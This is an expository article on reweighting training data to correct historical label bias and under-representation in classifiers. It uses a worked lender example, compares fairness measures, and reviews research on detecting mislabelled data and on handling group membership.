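# Iterative reweighting of training data to correct historical bias in classifiers, and how it fails

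## What reweighting is and what it is meant to correct

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts without changing the example itself. Developers use it on classifiers that help decide who gets a loan, a job or medical care, when they suspect that past decisions in the training data treated some group unfairly. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out a simple version in which the developer fixes the weights once, before training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, still describe that version as widely used. In iterative reweighting, the developer trains a model, measures how it treats each group, adjusts the weights and trains again.

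Reweighting is meant to correct historical bias, which is past unfair treatment that remains in the data's labels, in who appears in the data, or in both.

### Classifiers, labels, loss and weights

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "approve" and "reject". Developers train it on examples of past cases. Each example has features, such as a loan applicant's income, existing debt and years in the same job, and a label, which is the answer the classifier should give for that case. A lender might use the label 1 for "creditworthy" and 0 for "not creditworthy".

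Training a classifier means searching for the settings that minimize the training loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the labels. A common choice is the logarithmic loss. If the classifier gives an example probability p of being positive, the loss for that example is −log p when its label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when its label is 0. A confident mistake therefore adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one.

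Ordinary training averages this cost over all examples and counts each of them equally. Reweighting puts a number in front of each example's cost:

(1/m) · Σ wᵢ · L(yᵢ, h(xᵢ))

Here m is the number of examples, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of example i, h is the classifier, L is the loss and wᵢ is the weight. An example with weight 2 has the same effect as two copies of it. For training procedures that cannot take weights, Kamiran and Calders draw a new sample from the data, duplicating some examples and dropping others in proportion to the weights.

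Reweighting can change a classifier's decision on a set of applicants with identical features, who must all get the same score p. If the positive labels in the set have total weight W₊ and the negative labels W₋, the loss for the set is −W₊ log p − W₋ log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = W₊ / (W₊ + W₋). With a cut-off of one half, the classifier then approves the whole set if W₊ > W₋ and rejects it otherwise.

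### How past discrimination enters the data

Historical bias can enter training data through wrong labels. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau that wants to automate the matching of candidates to jobs and counts a match as successful if the company hired the candidate. For senior board posts, companies systematically favoured Caucasian men, so the labels mix suitability with favouritism, and a model that fits them closely will reproduce both. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, describe the general case, in which the true label is never observed and the recorded label comes from a decision-maker who tries to be accurate but is biased against some groups. This produces label bias, meaning that recorded labels are wrong more often, and in one direction, for one group.

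Regulators have begun to look at labels of this kind. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the lender Earnest Operations had trained its underwriting models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions" and had failed to test them for unequal effects on different groups (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Metrey, *No AI Law?*, 2025).

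The other route is under-representation, where members of a group are missing from the training data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) models a disadvantaged group whose members are missing at a rate that may depend on their true label. If qualified members are the ones missing, the group looks less qualified than it is. Credit files, for example, leave out many people. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025), a study for the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, estimates that 7.0 million American adults (2.7%) had no credit record in December 2020, and another 9.8% had a record too thin or too old to score. The update doesn't break these figures down by group, but the bureau's 2015 study did. It found that about 15% of Black and Hispanic consumers had no record, compared with 9% of White consumers, according to National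 Mortgage Professional's *CFPB*, a trade-press summary. The bureau has since cut that study's overall estimate roughly in half, so the group figures are probably too high as well.

Deleting the column that records group membership seldom corrects the bias, because a classifier can infer the group from other features. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these features redundant encodings. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees with and without the column and compared the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Removing the column reduced the gap on Dutch census data from 34.9 to 17.9 percentage points, which is still large. On a German credit dataset the gap fell from 11.1 to 9.3, and on US census data it rose from 16.5 to 16.7.

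### Three measures of fairness

A developer has to specify which gap to correct. Here Ŷ is the classifier's prediction, Y is the label and G is the group, with 1 as the favourable value of Ŷ and Y.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the classifier approves:

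P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds a second condition to equal opportunity, namely equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom the classifier approves:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

In lending, demographic parity means that the same share of each group gets a loan. Equal opportunity means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan regardless of group. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default.

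Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on two grounds. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and approving unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen unintentionally when the lender has little data on the second group. Second, parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups have different base rates (the share of a group that has the positive label). Equal opportunity and equalized odds always allow a perfect classifier, but both take the label Y as given. Hardt and colleagues have in mind a true outcome, such as default on a loan. If Y is instead a biased loan officer's decision, a developer who checks either measure is checking it against biased labels. Blum and Stangl include this problem in their model by testing every constraint on the corrupted data.

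### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The records mark 400 of A's applicants and 40 of B's as creditworthy. In truth, half of each group is creditworthy. Past loan officers judged A correctly but recorded 60 of B's 100 creditworthy applicants as not creditworthy.

The features split each group into a promising half and an unpromising half, but 10% of each half truly belongs to the other class. Different features indicate promise in the two groups. In A it might be a long credit history, and in B a long record of paying rent on time. The classifier therefore has to learn about B from B's own labels. Blum and Stangl allow for the same difference in their model, since otherwise a lender could learn the right rule from A's data and apply it to everyone.

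| Applicants | Number | Truly creditworthy | Labelled creditworthy | Labelled not creditworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, promising half | 400 | 360 | 360 | 40 |
| A, unpromising half | 400 | 40 | 40 | 360 |
| B, promising half | 100 | 90 | 36 | 64 |
| B, unpromising half | 100 | 10 | 4 | 96 |

Without weights, the classifier approves A's promising half, where positive labels outnumber negative ones 360 to 40. It rejects B's promising half, where only 36 of 100 labels are positive, and B's unpromising half as well, so nobody in B gets a loan. The loan officers approved 40 of B's applicants, so the classifier trained on their decisions is harsher on B than they were.

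Blum and Stangl show that a classifier can learn the same blanket rejection when qualified people are missing from the data, but in this example it would take many more missing people than wrong labels. B's promising half holds 90 qualified applicants and 10 unqualified ones. The majority reverses once officers mislabel more than 40 of the 90, or once more than 80 of them are missing. Fewer wrong labels are needed because each one removes a positive example and adds a negative one, while an absence only removes a positive one.

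### The weights of Kamiran and Calders

Kamiran and Calders start from what the data would look like if group and label were independent. Each combination of group and label then has an expected share of the data, which is the group's share multiplied by the label's share. The weight is that expected share divided by the observed one:

W(group, label) = (number in group × number with label) / (total × number in group with label)

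The lender has 440 positive labels and 560 negative ones among its 1,000 applicants, which gives

- A, positive: (800 × 440) / (1,000 × 400) = 0.88
- A, negative: (800 × 560) / (1,000 × 400) = 1.12
- B, positive: (200 × 440) / (1,000 × 40) = 2.2
- B, negative: (200 × 560) / (1,000 × 160) = 0.7

After weighting, B's 40 positive labels count as 88 out of 200 and A's 400 count as 352 out of 800. Both come to 44%, the share of positive labels in the whole dataset, so the weighted data has no gap between the groups.

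Weighting leaves every label unchanged. Kamiran and Calders also tried a more intrusive method called massaging, which changes some of them. In this example, massaging would reach the same 44% by switching 48 of B's negative labels to positive and 48 of A's positive labels to negative. Jiang and Nachum prefer weights partly because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

After reweighting, the 36 positive labels in B's promising half weigh 36 × 2.2 = 79.2 and the 64 negative ones weigh 64 × 0.7 = 44.8, so the classifier now approves these applicants. In B's unpromising half, the positive labels weigh 8.8 and the negative ones 67.2, so it still rejects them. Decisions about A do not change. The three measures can then be computed against both the applicants' true qualifications and the lender's records.

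| Measure | Group A | Group B, no weights | Group B, weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| True positive rate, against the truth | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| False positive rate, against the truth | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| True positive rate, against the records | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| False positive rate, against the records | 10% | 0% | 40% |

The weighted classifier meets all three measures when judged against people's true qualifications. Judged against the lender's records, it fails equalized odds, because it approves 64 members of B whom the officers marked as unqualified, 54 of whom are in fact qualified. The weights raise true accuracy from 82% to 90% but lower accuracy on the records from 88% to 85.2%. A lender with only its records would see a small loss in accuracy and could not tell from those figures that the records are wrong. If B's labels were accurate, the same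 weights would approve 64 unqualified people in order to reach 36 qualified ones.

### Why one pass may not be enough

The weights make group and label independent in the training data but do not directly constrain the classifier's predictions. Kamiran and Calders claim only that a classifier trained on the weighted data is "likely" to discriminate less.

With a small change to the example, reweighting no longer corrects the classifier. Suppose the features predict qualification less accurately for B, so that 40% of each half, instead of 10%, truly belongs to the other class. B's promising half then has 24 positive and 76 negative labels, and its unpromising half has 16 and 84. The totals for B are still 40 and 160, so the weights are the same and there is still no gap in the weighted data. But in the promising half, the positive labels have a total weight of 24 × 2.2 = 52.8, and the negative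 labels 76 × 0.7 = 53.2. The classifier therefore rejects all of B again, although 60% of that half is qualified.

Anyone who checked the trained model's approval rates would see that it approves half of A and nobody in B. Raising the weight on B's positive labels by 5%, to 2.31, and retraining would give the promising half of B a total positive weight of 55.4 against a negative weight of 53.2. The classifier would then approve that half and still reject the unpromising half, so the two groups would have equal approval rates.

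Iterative reweighting automates that correction. In Jiang and Nachum's version, the developer trains a classifier with equal weights, measures its fairness gap, shifts the weights in proportion to the gap, and trains again. Each pass is called a round. Other iterative methods differ in what they measure and how they turn the measurement into weights.

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing*, compared fixed and iterative weights on the Adult dataset, which contains census records of 48,842 people. The task is to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the groups are men and women. A plain logistic regression had a demographic parity gap of 16.33 percentage points on test data. Kamiran and Calders' fixed weights reduced it to 8.04, Jiang and Nachum's loop to 1.01, and Hu and colleagues' own loop to 0.14.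 Accuracy fell from 84.5% with no weights to 83.4% with the fixed weights and about 82.3% with either loop.

The fixed weights widened the equal opportunity gap from 9.13 points to 15.01, partly because they aim at demographic parity. Hu and colleagues ran the iterative methods separately for each fairness measure, and got the equal opportunity gap down to 1.19 points with Jiang and Nachum's method and 0.08 with their own. They report the gap without a sign, so the fixed weights may also have pushed women's true positive rate above men's.

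## Deciding whether the data are biased, and how

In the lender example, the weights corrected the classifier because past loan officers had mislabelled 60 creditworthy members of B. A real lender has only the records, which could be exactly the same if the officers had judged everyone correctly. The developer has to find out which happened before choosing weights, because the same weights would make the classifier worse if the officers' judgements were correct.

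### One table, two stories

In the biased-label story, half of B's 200 applicants are creditworthy, and the officers missed most of them. In the accurate-label story, only 40 are creditworthy, 36 in the promising half and 4 in the unpromising half, and the officers identified every one. Kamiran and Calders' weights depend only on the recorded counts, so they are the same in both stories, but their effect on B is very different.

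| Classifier | If B's labels are biased | If B's labels are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| No weights: refuses all of B | Refuses 100 creditworthy people, makes no bad loans | Refuses 40 creditworthy people, makes no bad loans |
| Weights: approves B's promising half | Refuses 10 creditworthy people, makes 10 bad loans | Refuses 4 creditworthy people, makes 64 bad loans |

The weights work by moving the cut-off that the classifier applies to each group. Take a set of applicants from one group with identical features, and let s be the share of them with a positive label. If positive labels in that group have weight w₊ and negative labels w₋, the classifier approves the set when s·w₊ > (1 − s)·w₋, which rearranges to

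s > w₋ / (w₊ + w₋)

Weighting changes the cut-off from 50% for everyone to 0.7 / (2.2 + 0.7) = 24% for B and 1.12 / (0.88 + 1.12) = 56% for A.

If the labels are accurate, s is the chance that an applicant will repay. The classifier then lends to a member of B with a 25% chance of repaying and refuses a member of A with a 55% chance. At B's cut-off, the lender accepts about three defaults for every loan repaid. If the labels are biased, only 40% of B's creditworthy applicants have a positive label, so when 24% of B are recorded as creditworthy, 60% actually are. The same weights then make the classifier slightly stricter with B than with A.

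### Blum and Stangl's models of the bias

Blum and Stangl work out which corrections succeed when the developer knows what kind of bias is present. They start from the best classifier anyone could build from the features, which in the lender's case approves the promising half of each group. Three numbers describe the true population. B's share of it is r (0.2 in the example), the best classifier approves a share p of each group (0.5), and a person's true label differs from that classifier's prediction with probability η (0.1). A's data are clean. B's data can go wrong in two ways:

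- Under under-representation, each positive example from B stays in the data with probability β and otherwise disappears.
- Under label bias, each positive example from B stays in the data but becomes negative with probability ν. In the biased-label story ν is 0.6.

For under-representation, Blum and Stangl give each remaining positive example from B the weight 1/β, so that it also stands for the missing ones. For label bias, they multiply the weight of B's positive labels by a factor Z that brings B's ratio of positive to negative labels up to A's. With b for the share of A that has a positive label,

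Z = (1 − b(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − b))

For the lender this is (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.5) = 4. The same figure follows from the counts, since the ratio of positives to negatives is 400 to 400 for A and 40 to 160 for B, and 1 / 0.25 = 4. After reweighting, B's promising half has a positive weight of 144 and a negative weight of 64, while its unpromising half has 16 and 96, so the classifier approves the right people.

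The factor doesn't have to be exact. The classifier approves B's promising half if Z is above 64/36 = 1.78, and doesn't approve the unpromising half if Z is below 96/4 = 24. Kamiran and Calders' weights amount to a factor of 2.2/0.7 = 3.14, well within this range. The range narrows quickly as the features become less informative. In the earlier variant of the example, where 40% of each half belongs to the other class, the factor has to lie between 76/24 = 3.17 and 84/16 = 5.25, so Kamiran and Calders' weights narrowly failed, while Z = 4 would have worked in a single pass. Their weights bring both groups to the overall ratio of 44 to 56, whereas Blum and Stangl leave A's weights unchanged and raise B to A's level.

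A third possible explanation for the same records is that the officers judged everyone correctly, but 120 creditworthy members of B never entered the data. B would originally have had 160 creditworthy applicants and 160 others, so β is 40/160 and the weight 1/β is again 4. The lender can therefore compute the right weight without knowing whether labels are wrong or people are missing, provided that the two groups are equally creditworthy.

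The distinction between label bias and underrepresentation still matters, partly because it determines which fairness constraints a developer can use. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also reports experiments in which flipping a disadvantaged group's positive labels, in proportions ranging from none to all, damaged equal opportunity much more than removing members of the group did.

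### Which constraints recover the best classifier

A developer can constrain training instead of changing weights, by picking the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the biased data among all those that satisfy a fairness measure on the same data. Blum and Stangl ask when this procedure finds the best classifier for the true population.

Equal opportunity works well on the lender's records, where the best classifier has a true positive rate of 90% in both groups. The bias affects B's positive examples at random, regardless of their features, so the best classifier approves the same share of those that remain. The constraint also rules out refusing only B, since a classifier that approves none of B's positives must also refuse all of A's. Measured against the records, the best classifier makes 148 errors, refusing everyone makes 440 and approving everyone makes 560. Without the constraint,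 the classifier with the fewest errors approves A's promising half and refuses all of B. It makes only 120 errors, but its true positive rates are 90% for A and 0% for B.

Blum and Stangl turn this comparison into two conditions. Writing β₊ and β₋ for the chances that a positive or a negative example from B stays in the data, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

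(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The upper line means that the best classifier makes fewer errors on the biased data than refusing everyone would, and the lower line means that it makes fewer than approving everyone would. The lender's values are 0.584 and 0.824. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both conditions hold no matter how severe the bias is.

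Equalized odds fails on the lender's data because it rules out the best classifier, whose false positive rates, measured on the records, are 10% for A and 40% for B. When B's positives are missing rather than mislabelled, equalized odds works as well as equal opportunity because the negative labels are all correct.

Blum and Stangl dismiss demographic parity for both under-representation and label bias. Their counterexample for under-representation is clear. Suppose half of each group is qualified, the features are perfectly informative, and half of B's qualified members are missing from the data. The best classifier then approves half of the A members in the data but only a third of the B members, which violates parity. For label bias they write only that parity has similar limitations, but the lender example is a counterexample to that claim. Mislabelling removes nobody from the data, so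 the best classifier still approves half of each group and satisfies parity exactly. It also makes fewer errors on the records than any other classifier with equal approval rates.

The later paper *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) supports the correction. It gives exact conditions under which demographic parity succeeds, and the lender meets them, with the same values of 0.584 and 0.824. But the conditions also hold in Blum and Stangl's counterexample, where the best classifier clearly violates parity on the biased data. The theorem is therefore a more reliable guide when labels are wrong than when people are missing from the data.

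| Method | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers, under the conditions above | Recovers, under the conditions above | Recovers, under the conditions above |
| Equalized odds | Recovers, under the same conditions | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Can recover, contrary to Blum and Stangl | Fails in general |

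### Two biases that hide each other

Reweighting fails in the last column because two biases can offset each other in the observed base rate. In Blum and Stangl's example, the features are perfectly informative and the true base rate is one quarter in both groups. If group B has 400 members, 100 are qualified. Two thirds of the 300 unqualified members are missing from the data, which leaves 100, and decision-makers then mislabel half of the qualified members. The data contain 200 members of B, 50 labeled positive and 150 negative, so the observed base rate is still one quarter.

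B's recorded base rate is 25%, matching both A's rate and the true rate, so a comparison of the groups shows no gap and every weight comes out as 1. Yet the labels of B's qualified members now split 50 to 50, so approving them gives the same training error as refusing the whole group. If mislabelling rises from 50% to 60%, the split becomes 40 to 60 and the recorded base rate drops to 20%. Reweighting then gives B's positive labels 1.33 times the weight of its negative ones. This raises the 40 only to 53, which is less than 60, so the weighted classifier still refuses all of B. Training with an equal opportunity constraint still finds the right classifier, because in both groups that classifier approves everyone whose label remains positive.

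An equal share of positive labels across groups is weak evidence that the data are unbiased, and a developer who relies on reweighting alone needs to establish that the data contain only one kind of bias.

### What the models take for granted

Blum and Stangl assume that the two groups have equal true base rates. With this assumption, the developer can calculate ν from the lender's table: the recorded rates are 20% for B and 50% for A, so ν is 1 − 20/50, or 0.6. But the calculation gives 0.6 even if every label is accurate. If 30% of B were truly creditworthy, the correct figure would be one third. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption only for some settings, such as offences for which arrest rates differ sharply between groups while offending rates are similar.

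They also assume unlimited data, clean labels for group A, a single noise rate η, and a bias that depends only on group and true label. Sharma and Deshpande relax several of these assumptions. They let the noise vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half, and obtain the same conditions for equal opportunity. For arbitrary populations, they let the classifier abstain on uncertain cases and recover the right decision on the rest. They also cover restricted families of classifiers, provided the best one stays best under small distortions of the data. Their results still assume either equal base rates or that the best classifier already satisfies equal opportunity on the true population. They also show that if the same bias recurs and removes some of group B's negative examples each time, even the equal opportunity constraint eventually stops working.

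*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) shows that reweighting can recover the best classifier, but this result similarly assumes that the developer knows the bias. In its experiments, many leading fairness methods varied widely in performance on training data with deliberately added under-representation and label bias.

A developer can at least test a suspected bias against the records. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) derives properties that biased data must have if a given assumption about the true population and a given kind of bias both hold. Under label bias, for example, the recorded chance of a positive label is a straight-line function of the true chance. For the lender, the recorded chance is 0.4 times the true chance, so no set of B applicants, however well qualified, can have a recorded rate above 40%. The example's rates of 36% and 4% are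 within this limit, but a recorded rate of 65% among B applicants with excellent credentials would rule out a uniform 60% mislabelling rate. Missing people impose no such ceiling, because their absence multiplies the odds rather than the chance. A set with true odds of 9 to 1 would still have recorded odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

Favier and colleagues also consider another definition of a fair world, in which people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group, while base rates may differ. A developer who accepts this definition can check for bias by comparing members of A and B with matching features. This doesn't help the lender, because different features indicate promising applicants in the two groups. Checks like these can rule out some explanations of the data, but several may remain, and choosing between them takes information that the data don't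 contain.

### Judging a sample again

The most direct way to get that information is to have people who don't know the applicants' group judge some of the cases again. In the biased-label story, 60 of B's 160 negative labels are wrong. A reviewer who rechecked ten of the 160 at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding no error, so even a sample this small can distinguish this story from the accurate-label one.

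Estimating the size of the bias takes more work. With 40 files, the reviewer would expect to find 15 errors, give or take 6. That puts the number of wrong labels between roughly 36 and 84, and B's true base rate between 38% and 62%. The estimate is imprecise, but it replaces the assumption of equal base rates with a measurement. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a way to use such a sample. The developer writes the suspected bias into the model as a set of probabilities and sets their values from domain knowledge or from a small subset of cases with both biased and unbiased labels.

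Auditors with small samples may rely on extra assumptions to get more from their data. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combines a few true labels with many unlabelled cases to estimate gaps such as the difference in true positive rates. Its simulations included a competing method that assumes the model's score behaves the same way in both groups among cases with the same true label. That method gave the most precise estimates when the assumption held, but when it did not, the estimates were still precise and understated the bias.

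A reviewer who judges the cases again may share the officers' prejudice, and nobody can say for certain whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Checking labels also reveals nothing about people missing from the data, so the developer has to ask how the records came about. Favier and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration's system for selecting parents to audit led to thousands of false fraud accusations and harmed people without Dutch nationality the most. The system's dataset relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people for the same conduct.

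### Comparing the label with what it stands for

The label is often a convenient substitute for what the developer cares about. If someone has also recorded the real thing, the two can be compared across groups. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, made this comparison for a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The manufacturer had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for health needs. The researchers had the algorithm's scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital.

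The algorithm looked fair when its scores were compared with patients' costs, but not when they were compared with patients' health. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, where the programme selected patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Tests for diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The bias came from using cost as the label, since Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers to care and to the way the health system treats Black patients. In a simulation that removed the health gap at equal scores, the Black share of patients selected automatically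 rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label used in training | Black share of top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits, hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
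| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models predicted reasonably well, but the choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any reweighting. Where a better label exists, using it is more reliable than reweighting, which leaves every wrong label in place.

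The comparison needs a second measurement for everyone, and it is only as reliable as that measurement. A count of diagnoses, for instance, misses illnesses that no doctor has recorded, which is why the laboratory results matter here.

The lender is worse placed to check its officers' decisions against repayment, because it sees repayment only for the people they approved. In the biased-label story, all 400 approved members of A and all 40 approved members of B are creditworthy, so both groups repay equally well and comparing their repayment rates reveals no bias. The errors are all among the people the lender turned away. To find them, it would have to lend to some of those applicants or get their repayment records from elsewhere.

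### Software that looks for wrong labels

When nobody can recheck many cases, software can suggest which ones to look at. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025), in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, present a method called DeCoLe that needs only the features, the recorded labels and group membership. It works in three steps:

1. Train a separate classifier for each group and use it to predict, for every member, the chance of a positive recorded label. Each prediction comes from a model that did not train on that person.
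2. Compute two thresholds per group: the average prediction among people with a positive label, and the average among people with a negative label.
3. Flag anyone with a negative label whose prediction reaches the upper threshold, and anyone with a positive label whose prediction is at or below the lower one.

On the lender's data, B's predictions would be 0.36 for the promising half and 0.04 for the other half, and its thresholds would be 0.328 and 0.168. The method would flag all 64 negative labels in B's promising half and the 4 positive labels in the other half. In A, where the thresholds are 0.82 and 0.18, it would flag 80 labels. In the biased-label story, 54 of the 148 flagged labels are wrong. The shortlist is useful because it contains 54 of the 60 errors, whereas 148 cases drawn at random would contain about 9.

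In the accurate-label story the input is identical, so the method flags the same 148 people, all of them mistakenly. No method that uses only the recorded data can tell the two stories apart. Li and colleagues rightly present DeCoLe as a way to direct human reviewers. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) described an earlier version that deleted the flagged cases instead. For the lender, deletion would leave only positive labels in B's promising half, so the classifier would approve that half whether or not its members can repay.

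Li and colleagues prove that their method identifies all the mislabelled examples and no others if fewer than half of each group's positives and fewer than half of its negatives are mislabelled, and the predictions meet certain conditions. This guarantee doesn't cover the lender's data, because 60% of B's creditworthy applicants are mislabelled.

Testing such methods on real bias is difficult. In *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) could not observe the fair labels behind their real-world data, so they treated the recorded labels as clean and added bias themselves. Label bias is well documented in hate speech data, where annotators are more likely to miss hatred directed at LGBTQ people. Li and colleagues found a rare dataset of online posts that has ordinary labels, higher-quality labels and the group each post targets. Their method, DeCoLe, found more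 of the wrong labels than earlier detectors and improved detection for every group.

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) uses a model's mistakes to find mislabelled training examples. An influence function estimates how much the loss on a test example would change if one training example counted slightly more. Training examples that raise the loss on many misclassified test examples are suspected of having false labels. In a test on images of handwritten 4s and 9s, the researchers relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. At one threshold the method caught almost 90% of the false labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. On chest X-rays, where they hid 20% of the positive diagnoses of fluid around the lungs, the false labels were much harder to separate from the correct ones. Of the ten training images ranked most harmful for one misdiagnosed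 patient, three had false labels.

The method also needs correct test labels, because they determine which predictions count as mistakes. If the lender's test labels came from the same officers, the model's rejection of a creditworthy member of B whom the officers also rejected would count as correct, and the case would drop out of the calculation. The lender would need a small set of trustworthy labels to run the search, and it could already use those to estimate the bias directly.

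## Obtaining group membership and being allowed to use it

The lender can't compute the weights until it knows who belongs to group B, because Kamiran and Calders' formula uses counts of people by group and label. An iterative method also needs membership in every round to measure the gap between the groups, and the lender needs it after launch to check whether the gap has come back. The classifier may take membership as an input too, but the lender can instead use it only for the weights and checks.

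### When the group records are wrong

Organisations that lack demographic records sometimes infer membership from names, locations or photos, and make errors. Small errors can be enough to undo the correction the weights make. Suppose the lender's records put 10% of each group into the other group at random, and the classifier uses only the applicants' other features. The records show 20 members of B as A and 80 members of A as B. Recorded group B has 260 people, and 29% of them have a positive label, compared with 20% of the real group B. The gap between the groups looks smaller than it is, so the weight on B's positive labels falls from 2.2 to 1.51 and the weight on its negative labels rises from 0.70 to 0.79.

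In B's promising half, where a tenth of the people now get A's weights, the positive labels have a total weight of 52.0 and the negative ones 52.6, so the classifier again refuses everyone in B. Most of the damage comes from the 80 members of A, since random errors in a large group can overwhelm a small one.

An iterative method is less affected by these errors. After the first round, the lender would measure approval rates of 49% for people recorded as A and 15% for people recorded as B, a gap of 33 points when the real gap is 50. The lender would still raise B's weights and would stop at the right point, because a classifier that approves half of each real group also approves half of each recorded group.

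That only works if the errors are random. In an extreme case, the lender infers membership from neighbourhood, and everyone in B's promising half lives among members of A. It then records only the 100 people in the unpromising half as B. As the lender raises the weights to close the gap, the classifier will eventually approve that half, where 90 people are not creditworthy, while still refusing the promising half.

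Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, tested how random errors in group records affect 14 classifiers on four datasets, which covered public health insurance, employment, law school admissions and hospital readmission for diabetes. They switched each person's recorded sex with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, trained the classifiers on the altered records and measured fairness against the true ones. Kamiran and Calders's method, which gives each combination of group and label a fixed weight, was one of four that did consistently well. Of the three methods designed to tolerate wrong group records, one did well and the other two had poor accuracy.

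The result is encouraging, but there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. When recorded sex was switched in half of the records, it carried no information, so every weight would have been close to 1 and training almost the same as without weights. The correction can't explain a good score at that setting. On two of the datasets, ordinary classifiers were already roughly fair. The fairness measure also averages the signed gaps in true positive and false positive rates, so gaps of 10 and −10 points give a perfect score.

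One of the four successful methods never uses group membership. Ghosh and colleagues still advise caution with it, because a developer needs some good demographic data to check that such a method works and keeps working.

### Hiding membership from the deployed model

Many developers use group membership in training but leave it out of the finished model, hoping to avoid treating people differently by group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this often fails. If the other features fully reveal membership, a flexible enough model can infer it and apply any rule it could have applied with the group column. If they reveal it only partly, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

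The lender's weights show how this happens. In the original example, different features mark out A and B, so each set of applicants with identical features comes from one group. Now suppose that a set contains members of both, and that the same share of each has a positive label. The classifier has to give everyone in the set the same answer, and its cut-off depends on the mix:

| Set of applicants with identical features | Share of positive labels needed for approval |
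|---|---|
| All B | 24% |
| 80% B, 20% A | 29% |
| 10% B, 90% A | 52% |
| All A | 56% |

If 40% of the labels in each set are positive, the classifier approves a member of A who looks like B and refuses a member of B who looks like A.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrate the effect with simulated hiring data in which past employers chose people only on experience, and men had more of it. A method that equalised hiring rates without using sex as an input relied partly on hair length. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them hired.

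Their second example uses about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Faculty had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers added discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. In the half of the applications held back for testing, the fairness method changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection. Five of the 43 were women, the group the method was meant to help, and all five had features more typical of men.

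Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given pair of approval rates, the most accurate rule uses group membership openly, ranking people within each group and setting a separate cut-off for each. A rule that doesn't use membership can at best match it. In the admissions data, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's without any correction. The method that hid sex could raise this to 77.6% at most, whereas separate cut-offs reached 78.3% at the same accuracy and almost 100% if accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The proof assumes that the developer knows everyone's true chance of a positive label, and it measures accuracy against the recorded labels, so it doesn't help a lender whose labels are wrong.

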